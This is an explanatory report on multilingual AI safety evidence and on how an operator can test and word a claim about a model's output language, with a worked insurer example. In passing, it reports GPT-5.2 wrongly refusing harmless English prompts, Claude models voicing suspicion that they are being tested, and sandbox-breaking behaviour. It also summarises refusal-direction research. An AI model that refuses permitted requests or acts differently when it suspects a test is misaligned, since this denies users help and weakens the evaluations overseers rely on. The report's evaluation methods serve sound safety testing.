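The strongest recent models look much more consistent. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark reviewed by doctors and other experts, put open-ended health questions to four commercial models in nine languages, with 400 replies per language from each model. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions, mostly in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2.0%). The newer GPT-5.4 refused two questions out of 3,600, o4-mini refused one, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These answers showed almost none of the over-caution the Swiss court saw.

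An AI grader gave GPT-5.4's answers an average quality score of 4.31 out of 5 in the six languages with the most digital text and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.93 in both groups. This is good evidence that a strong model can be equally useful in languages with little training text.

The same benchmark shows why refusal rates alone can't establish that a safety result holds in another language. A model can answer every question and still give dangerous advice, or reply in a language the patient can't read. Across the ten models graded, 22.5% of the Zulu replies and 16.6% of the Swahili replies scored 2 or less for safety. Wrong-language or mixed-language text affected 30.9% of the Zulu replies and 17.0% of the Swahili replies. All eight models other than the two commercial ones did worse in the language group that includes Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

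Commercial models have also handled harmful requests well in little-used languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined what models write when they don't call a tool. Four closed models refused in all 234 Lao replies and all 192 Haitian Creole replies that the researchers audited. Open models varied. Qwen 3.5 27B gave no harmful text replies, while Gemma 4 31B gave them in up to 24.5% of cases in Igbo.

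The audit also found that a small model can look safe because it doesn't understand the request. Qwen 2.5 3B refused only 22.2% of the Lao requests. In the other 77.8%, it misread the request or said it couldn't read the language. Those replies are harmless, but they aren't evidence of a safeguard, and the model might comply if asked in a language it knows.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated different parts of harmful prompts separately. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the prompts in each of the nine arrangements, while a Mistral model's refusal rate varied more. These results concern the language of the prompt, so they support transferring safety results only across input languages.

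Other results from commercial models point the opposite way. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model neutral prompts about groups of people in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili, while Gemini refused in neither. The refusals were mistakes, since the prompts were harmless, and the researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 reacted to particular English words more than to meaning.

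The internal workings of language models also give a reason to expect safety to carry over between languages. Researchers have found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, roughly a pattern that grows stronger when the model is about to refuse. Earlier work found that when a model was well trained in a language, a direction measured in that language also controlled refusal in others. If a model recognises danger in much the same way in every language, safety training in English should help in the others too.

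*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that a refusal direction measured in one language works in others in only some cases. Directions measured in English and Belarusian carried over broadly to other languages. Those from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model's safety training had worked poorly, had little or no effect on any language, including each other. Similarity between two directions didn't reliably predict whether one would work in the other's language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly found that safety training with examples only in widely used languages worked consistently worse than training with a mixture that included less-used ones.

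This research mainly concerns how a model reads a request. A shared direction for refusal would explain why a model recognises the same Spanish request as harmful whichever language it replies in. Changing only the output language should then make little difference. Llama's translations into French suggest that it can matter for some models, at least on borderline content.

### Which inferences the evidence supports

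If a model gets good safety results in English, it is reasonable to expect similar average results in another widely used language. In the joint test, the average gap between English and French was about one point for both models. This expectation is less reliable for any single type of harm. Within that average, the models scored 6 to 8 points higher in French on private information and 8 to 10 points higher in English on attempts to override the model's rules.

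For languages with little training text, whether we can infer that English safety results hold depends on the model. The results for closed models in Lao, Haitian Creole and Zulu make it plausible that a current commercial model will behave much as it does in English, though each result covers one kind of task. For open models of around 30 billion parameters or fewer, the results in Igbo and Kannada are reason enough not to make that inference without a direct test.

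Neither inference extends from one model to another. In the joint test, results for Gemma and Qwen differed by up to 31 points in the same language, and the gap between English and Kannada did not run in the same direction for both. A low refusal rate on legitimate requests also doesn't show how a model handles harmful ones, or vice versa.

A supplier's English safety results come from English prompts, so they show how the model behaves when an English speaker gets an English reply. The inference that they also cover an English reply to a Spanish speaker matters most for language confusion and has the least support. The Swiss results give a reason to doubt it, because the language of the instruction alone affected refusals. Hardly anyone has measured harmful compliance while keeping the prompt constant and changing the output language, so an operator that needs to know will have to run that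 test.

### A test that varies only the output language

The insurer's system prompt contains a line in Spanish telling the assistant to reply only in Spanish. For the test, the insurer makes a copy in which that line names English instead. Everything else stays the same, including the member's Spanish message, the retrieved documents, the model version and the sampling settings. Both versions have to name a language because, if only one did, the comparison would also measure the effect of giving a language instruction at all.

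1. **Collect two sets of requests.** One contains 300 improper requests in Spanish, such as attempts to get another member's records, which the assistant should refuse. The other contains legitimate requests that resemble them, such as a member asking for her own records. Without the second set, an assistant that refused everything in English would look perfectly safe.
2. **Write the requests as members would.** Native speakers should write them in everyday Spanish, and nothing in the prompt should announce a safety test.
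3. **Run every request three times in each output language.** The order should be random, so that a change in the supplier's servers partway through doesn't affect only one language.
4. **Record the language of every reply.** If the assistant answers in Spanish when told to use English, the reply stays in the results as a separate category.
5. **Have people who read both languages grade the replies.** To test the grading itself, a translator puts a sample of replies into the other language, and different graders mark the two versions. If the same reply passes in Spanish and fails in English, part of any gap comes from the graders.

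The insurer then needs one result per request in each language. A strict rule, under which the assistant passes only if it refused all three times, suits this case because a user who is refused can ask again. The invented results below are for the improper requests.

| | Refused in English | Not refused in English |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in Spanish | 270 | 21 |
| Not refused in Spanish | 4 | 5 |

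The assistant passed on 291 requests in Spanish (97.0%) and 274 in English (91.3%). Because each request appears in both languages, the insurer can use McNemar's test, which Garg and colleagues used to compare their prompts. It ignores the 275 requests with the same result in both languages and looks only at the 25 that changed. If the output language made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 4 is

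*p* = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(25, *k*) ÷ 2²⁵ ≈ 0.001

where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of 25. So the gap is very unlikely to be chance. The difference is 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 8.9. The insurer couldn't rely on its Spanish results for English replies.

If the changes had split evenly, 12 against 12, the insurer still couldn't say that the two languages were equally safe. With 300 requests, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3.2 points in favour of Spanish to 3.2 in favour of English. The insurer should decide before the test how large a gap it could accept. If its limit is 3 points, 300 requests are too few to show that the gap is smaller. About 600 would narrow the interval to 2.3 points either way.

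Another round of testing, with the same requests translated into English and answered in English, would show whether the supplier's English results apply to the insurer's members. If the assistant refuses reliably when both the request and the reply are in English, but not when it answers a Spanish message in English, the supplier's results are of little use here. The test should also include some longer conversations. *PowerBench* (2026) cites research by Marx and Dunaiski in which language significantly affected harmful output over several turns but not in single requests.

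The test makes the assistant write English on instruction, whereas language confusion produces English by mistake, and better statistics won't remove that difference. A model that fails to follow the instruction about language may also fail to follow others, including the one about members' records. The insurer can check for this by comparing the deliberate English replies with the accidental ones in its logs. In the earlier test, the assistant refused 15 of the 24 requests it answered in English by mistake (62.5%), far below the 91.3% here. If that difference persisted with more replies, the deliberate test would overstate how often the assistant refuses after an accidental switch, and the insurer would have to collect and grade enough accidental switches to measure that rate directly.

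## Writing an output-language claim that the evidence supports

The insurer now knows roughly how often its assistant replies in a language other than Spanish, and how well it refuses improper requests when it does. It still needs a written claim that a regulator can check against those measurements. Saying that "the assistant replies only in Spanish" would go too far, because no test, however large, could show that.

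### Three forms of claim

An operator can make a claim about the model's behaviour, about a check on its replies, or about its safety tests.

A behaviour claim is a claim that the model keeps to the declared output languages. The evidence for it is the wrong-language rate, measured under a stated counting rule and in the conditions the service meets in use. No test can show that the rate is zero, so the claim has to include an upper limit, such as "fewer than one reply in 1,000 is in the wrong language". Even a well-supported behaviour claim does not cover what those wrong-language replies contain.

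A blocking claim is a claim that every reply is checked before the user sees it and that replies in an undeclared language are stopped. To support it, the operator has to show that all text passes through the check, what share of wrong-language replies it catches, and what the user receives instead. The check works the same way regardless of why the model switched languages. For example, a check for unexpected scripts would have caught the Thai characters that a serving fault introduced into Claude's replies in 2025, even though the model itself had not changed.

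A coverage claim is that the safety tests include the languages the model is likely to slip into. To support it, the operator needs logs that show which languages those are and safety results for each one, using the prompts its own users write. The claim can be true even if the model leaves the declared languages fairly often. English is the obvious language to add, but others may matter too. In the joint test by government institutes, Vij and colleagues found mixed-language replies in every test language except English and French, and the Malay and Cantonese replies mixed in similar languages. An operator with Malay-speaking users might therefore have to test Indonesian as well.

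### How much harm the untested replies could add

A short calculation shows how the three claims fit together. Let *q* be the wrong-language rate, *r*ᵢₙ the share of harmful replies among those in the declared languages, and *r*ₒᵤₜ the share of harmful replies among the rest. Then:

harmful share of all replies ≤ (1 − *q*) × *r*ᵢₙ + *q* × *r*ₒᵤₜ

The two sides are equal when the rates are the true ones. An operator's tests give only upper limits on those rates, so the result is an upper limit too. A behaviour claim limits *q*, a blocking claim lowers the *q* that users experience, and a coverage claim limits *r*ₒᵤₜ.

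Suppose a service sends a million replies, *q* is 0.5% and *r*ᵢₙ is 0.1%. Then 995,000 replies are in the declared languages, and 995 of those are harmful. The other 5,000 are in languages nobody has tested. The table shows how many harmful replies they add under different assumptions.

| What the operator knows about *r*ₒᵤₜ | Harmful replies outside the declared languages | Total |
|---|---|---|
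| It equals *r*ᵢₙ (0.1%) | 5 | 1,000 |
| It is at most 3% | up to 150 | up to 1,145 |
| Nothing | 0 to 5,000 | 995 to 5,995 |

If the operator knows nothing about *r*ₒᵤₜ, half a percent of the replies could account for five sixths of the harm or for none of it.

### How many replies to test

The limits come from a simple rule. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent replies contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

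*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So if a test finds no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

| Replies tested, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
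| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. A tester who finds one wrong-language reply in 3,000 can therefore claim a rate below 0.16%, but no longer below 0.1%.

The rule assumes that the replies are independent. Three runs of 100 prompts don't count as 300 independent replies, since a prompt that causes a switch once is likely to do so again. Ten replies from one conversation are even less independent, because the model's earlier mistakes become part of its input. The simplest solution is to draw one reply from each conversation.

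Confidence also drops when an operator combines limits. If the limits on *q* and *r*ᵢₙ each hold with 95% confidence, the operator can be sure of only 90% confidence that both hold. Setting each limit at 3.7/*n* instead restores 95% confidence for the pair.

In the illustration, testing the language the model slips into takes far fewer replies than showing that it rarely slips. If 100 replies in that language contain nothing harmful, *r*ₒᵤₜ is at most 3% and the worst case falls from 5,000 harmful replies to 150. To get the same result from *q* alone, the operator would need to show that *q* is at most 0.015%, which takes 20,000 test replies with none in the wrong language. The smaller test is enough only if the 100 replies resemble the accidental ones and the model slips mainly into one language. If it slips into six languages about equally often, each needs its own test.

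### When switching is commoner in sensitive conversations

An average *q* can hide a much higher rate in the conversations that matter most. In the insurer's hypothetical test of 300 improper requests for medical records, 30 replies (10%) were not wholly in Spanish, twenty times the 0.5% rate in the illustration.

Suppose one message in a hundred is an improper request, so a million messages include 10,000 of them. At a switching rate of 10%, the assistant answers 1,000 of these partly or wholly in another language. If it did the same for only 0.4% of the other 990,000 messages, the overall rate would still be about 0.5%. If the same number of switches were spread evenly across all messages, only about 50 would fall on improper requests.

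In the same test, the assistant failed to refuse in 11 of the 30 replies that were not wholly in Spanish. At that rate, 1,000 switches would produce about 367 harmful replies, and 50 would produce about 18. An insurer that relied on the average would underestimate the number of harmful replies from switches by a factor of twenty. By comparison, about 800 of the Spanish replies to improper requests would be harmful, since the assistant failed to refuse in 24 of 270 such replies in the test.

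The bound still holds in these cases, but only if *r*ₒᵤₜ describes the wrong-language replies that actually occur. An estimate based on accidental switches in replies to questions about opening hours will be near zero. It is safer to divide the traffic into groups, such as improper requests, medical questions and everything else, apply the formula to each group, and average the results weighted by each group's share of the traffic.

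Wrong-language answers may cluster in sensitive conversations. In the published example of an early Claude Opus 4.6 answering an English prompt in Russian, the user was probably in distress. One conversation can't show a pattern, but it is a reason to measure sensitive conversations separately.

### What a blocking check does to the numbers

Suppose the operator adds a check that catches 99% of wrong-language replies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table shows how the check would sort the million replies.

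| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-language replies | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Replies in the declared languages | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| All | 14,900 | 985,100 | 1,000,000 |

The wrong-language rate among the replies that users see falls from 0.5% to about 0.005%. Even if every missed reply were harmful, users would see 50 harmful replies instead of 5,000. The operator can make this claim without knowing *r*ₒᵤₜ, which makes blocking attractive to an operator that can't test dozens of languages.

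Two thirds of the replies the check flags are false alarms, because good replies are so much more common than bad ones. If flags are independent, the check has about a 14% chance of flagging at least one reply in a conversation with ten. For comparison, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Fable 5 that block requests on certain topics. It estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It later worked to reduce the number of blocked requests, and Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer in early testing than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A language check as crude as the one in the table would probably need similar work before users accepted it.

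The operator must also decide what happens after the check flags a reply. Asking the model for another reply is the least disruptive option, but the new reply could also be in the wrong language. If 10% of the 14,900 second attempts were, the check would miss about 15 of them, in addition to the 50 it missed the first time. Some good replies would also fail repeatedly, for example because they contain a long list of English drug names. After two failures, the software could send a fixed message in Spanish with a phone number. A member with an urgent question would then have to ring, which is a small harm that belongs in the safety argument.

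Another option is to pass the request to a different model, but then the claim has to cover that model too. According to Help Net Security, when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request, an older model answers it. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles biology requests. An insurer's members would seldom trigger those blocks. But language behaviour can differ between Claude versions, so evidence about Fable's replies would not automatically apply to the older models.

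The detection rate needs evidence as well. To claim that the check catches 99% of wrong-language replies, the operator has to run it on 300 of them and have it catch all 300. If 0.5% of replies are in the wrong language, it takes about 60,000 ordinary replies to produce that many. Planted examples are quicker to make, but they tend to be easier to detect. A Spanish reply that switches to English mid-sentence, or that has a four-word English heading, is harder to catch than a page of English, so the test should contain the same mixture of errors as the logs.

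The check may also flag an English paragraph after the user has read it, because many chat services display text while the model is still writing it. To prevent this, the operator has to hold back each reply, or at least each line, until the check has finished.

### Two objections

The effort may seem excessive, because most wrong-language errors are small and strong commercial models make few of them on ordinary tasks. If 0.1% of replies are harmful both inside and outside the declared languages, and 0.5% of replies are in the wrong language, then a million replies would include about 995 harmful ones in the declared languages and five outside them. To double the total, about 20% of the wrong-language replies would have to be harmful, roughly 200 times the rate in the declared languages. The insurer has no reason to expect that for ordinary questions.

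The objection therefore holds for many services, provided that someone has checked *r*ₒᵤₜ. It fails where even a few harmful replies are too many. Suppose the insurer can tolerate no more than ten disclosures of medical records per million replies. Five thousand untested replies per million are 500 times that limit, so the insurer can't dismiss them as rare without knowing what is in them. Switches are also common in some conditions. When tested with mixed-language messages or a change of language mid-conversation, some of the models replied in the unexpected language most of the time. Someone looking for a weakness also doesn't send an average mix of messages, so the average switch rate may not apply to them.

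Another objection is that text can't harm a reader who doesn't understand it. A Spanish speaker who reads no English can't follow English instructions for something dangerous, and an English sales pitch won't persuade her. For harms that work by persuading or instructing the reader, an unreadable reply is probably less dangerous than a readable one.

But the insurer can't assume that its members read no English. Many people read a second language a little, and anyone can paste a reply into a translator, which a person who asked for something harmful has a particular reason to do. Some harms don't depend on the reader understanding the reply. Another member's name, date of birth and drug name look much the same in either language, so a reply in English can still reveal them. A computer command works whatever language surrounds it.

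An unreadable reply can also do harm by withholding help. A member who asks whether she may take two drugs together and gets an answer in English, which she can't read, might guess or do nothing. A test that counts only dangerous content would record that reply as safe. The operator should therefore count an unreadable reply to an urgent question as a failure, even if a bilingual reviewer finds nothing wrong with the advice.

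### What developers state about languages

An operator that buys its model can look for evidence in the supplier's system card, which some developers call a model card. Recent cards contain some information about languages, but much less than an operator needs to support an output-language claim.

The newest system card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anthropic announced them on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the card's summary of the model's training and those in earlier cards. In April, that summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview stated that Claude "will typically respond in the same language as the user's input" and that the quality of its output varies by language.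 If the November card keeps this wording, it tells operators what Claude normally does, but "typically" sets no limit on exceptions. The sentence also doesn't cover a user who mixes languages or an operator who wants one fixed language.

Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, were more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Replies from real traffic are therefore better evidence for a claim about output language than replies to obvious test questions, which the model may treat differently.

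The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, breaks down the model's harmlessness results by subject. The model was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on single requests, mainly those about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance. That passage doesn't list the test languages, so an operator would have to look for them in the body of the card.

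Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, OpenAI added a more general warning to the card that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". A new output language is a new setting in this sense, although OpenAI was not writing about languages.

The Mythos Preview card has the most specific list of test languages. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the card's appendix, reports that responses to harmful requests differed minimally across seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Spanish isn't among them, so the insurer could not cite this result for its own service. The model gave a harmless response 97.84% of the time overall, but failed on more than a quarter of the requests about illegal and controlled substances. An average like this could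 also hide a weakness of that size in one language and one subject.

Some multilingual tests measure accuracy rather than safety. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the company's first to compare a model's accuracy in English with its accuracy in several languages that have little training text. A high score would show that the model understands questions in Telugu, for example, but not that it refuses dangerous ones.

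Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) has a row for multilingual safety. It describes an automated test "across multiple languages" and reports a change of +0.1% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, noted as "non-egregious". The row doesn't name the languages or give a rate, so a reader can conclude that little changed on average between the two models but can't work out *r*ₒᵤₜ for any language.

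Outside testers sometimes test more languages. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes a multilingual assessment across 18 languages among its tests of seven models. Even a longer list of languages does little to support a claim about output language if it covers only the prompts.

A supplier's list of supported languages isn't sufficient evidence either, because it can omit languages the model can write in. One of the two models in the joint test by Vij and colleagues officially listed only English, yet it could write in other languages. If an operator declared English as the output language because the supplier listed only English, the model could still answer in Japanese.

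The insurer should ask its supplier for what the cards leave out: the languages of the safety prompts, the languages of the replies, the failure rate for each pairing of prompt and reply language, and the sampling settings. If the supplier doesn't know which languages the replies were in, the insurer will have to treat the test results as evidence about prompt languages only.

### A claim in full wording

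The insurer can't make a coverage claim for English because its assistant was clearly less reliable at refusing improper requests in that language. The insurer therefore makes a behaviour claim supported by a blocking claim, and discloses the English result. All the figures below are invented.

> **Output-language claim for the Spanish-language members' assistant, 1 December 2026.** The assistant answers members in Spanish. With 95% confidence, fewer than one in 1,000 of the replies that members receive contain text in another language, apart from the names of drugs, plans and forms on the attached list. Bilingual staff read 3,000 delivered replies, each from a different conversation in November 2026, and found no such text. That sample contains too few improper requests for medical records to support a separate figure, so staff also read the delivered replies to 300 of these requests. They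 found no other language, which puts the rate for these requests below 1% with 95% confidence. An automatic check scans every reply before the member sees it, including headings and the lines the assistant writes before it looks up a claim. If the check finds another language, the software has the model generate a new reply. If that also fails, the member receives a fixed message in Spanish with a phone number. The check caught all 300 wrong-language replies in a test drawn from the service's own logs. The safety evidence covers replies in Spanish. On three attempts at each of 300 improper requests, the assistant refused every time for 291 of them. The figure in English was 274, so the insurer does not claim that English replies are as safe, and it relies on the check to keep them from members. It has no safety evidence for replies in any other language. This claim excludes the model's reasoning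 text, which is mostly in English and which members do not see. The insurer stores that text, records its language, and has staff who read that language examine a sample each month. If the service starts to show members the reasoning, or a summary of it, that text becomes output and this claim lapses until the insurer has tested it. The claim applies to the model version, hosting platform, sampling settings, compression, system prompt and document collection on the attached record. It lapses if any of them changes in a way listed there, or if the check flags more than 2% of replies on any day.

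The opening sentence describes what the assistant does, and the limit follows immediately, so anyone quoting that sentence will also see the limit. The claim gives separate figures for ordinary messages and improper requests, because the assistant could do very well on ordinary messages and still do poorly on improper requests.

The sample is probably the weakest part. Members' questions in November may differ from those in January, when new insurance plans begin, and a new plan document could bring more English text into the prompts. The insurer could address this by drawing a new sample every quarter. At one minute per reply, reading 3,000 takes 50 hours, which is feasible for a large insurer but not for a small clinic. The clinic could read 300 replies and, if none are in the wrong language, claim a wrong-language rate below 1%.

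The insurer can reasonably leave reasoning text out of the claim, because it promised members Spanish replies, and forcing the model to reason in Spanish might reduce its accuracy. But the insurer can't use the Spanish-language evidence to argue that the reasoning is sound. Checking the reasoning requires reviewers who can read English, and the insurer has to state this in the claim, or a reader might assume that the Spanish-speaking staff had reviewed everything.

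### Changes that require new tests

The last paragraph of the claim is the most likely to fail in practice, because services change more often than documents. The table lists five changes after which the insurer should test again.

| Change | Why the old results may not hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: a new version or further tuning | Training can change which language the model answers in, as it did in the early Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole test matrix, and the safety tests in Spanish and English |
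| Sampling settings | A higher temperature or nucleus threshold lets in less likely tokens | The wrong-language rate, for ordinary and improper requests |
| Compression | It can harm one language while the average barely moves | The wrong-language rate in each declared language |
| Hardware or serving software | A fault can put foreign text into replies without any change to the model | Live replies, and a sample of the safety tests |
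| Retrieved content | Documents in a new language, or much longer ones, can pull replies away from Spanish | The matrix rows that use documents |

An operator might argue that a small update doesn't need all this. Anthropic made an argument like this in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though about sabotage rather than language. It reasoned that most of its arguments about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 also applied to Sonnet 4.6, partly because it had trained both with similar methods. It still ran alignment tests on Sonnet 4.6, though somewhat fewer.

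However, similar training is weak support for a claim about reply language, because versions of a single model can differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some snapshots were stronger on chemical and biological tasks, others on cybersecurity or on working independently. If skills vary within one training run, the insurer shouldn't assume that reply language stays the same. A test of 300 replies in the most error-prone conditions would at least show whether an update had made a large difference.

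A supplier's results can be out of date before the service opens if the operator uses different sampling settings. The capability scores in the Sonnet 4.6 card come from runs at the default temperature and nucleus threshold, so an operator that chooses other settings has in effect already made one of the changes in the table. The same applies to any supplier's test that doesn't state its settings, since nobody can tell whether they match the operator's.

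A hardware change is the hardest to notice because the supplier may not announce it. To test whether such changes matter, Vij and colleagues had the Japanese and Australian teams repeat the Japanese and Mandarin tests in slightly different serving environments. An insurer with no access to the supplier's servers can instead monitor how many replies its own check flags. With 10,000 replies a day and the rates in the blocking example, the check would flag about 149 a day, and random variation would usually move that count by no more than about 25. If the count passes 200, the 2% limit in the claim, the insurer should stop relying on the old results and find out what has changed.
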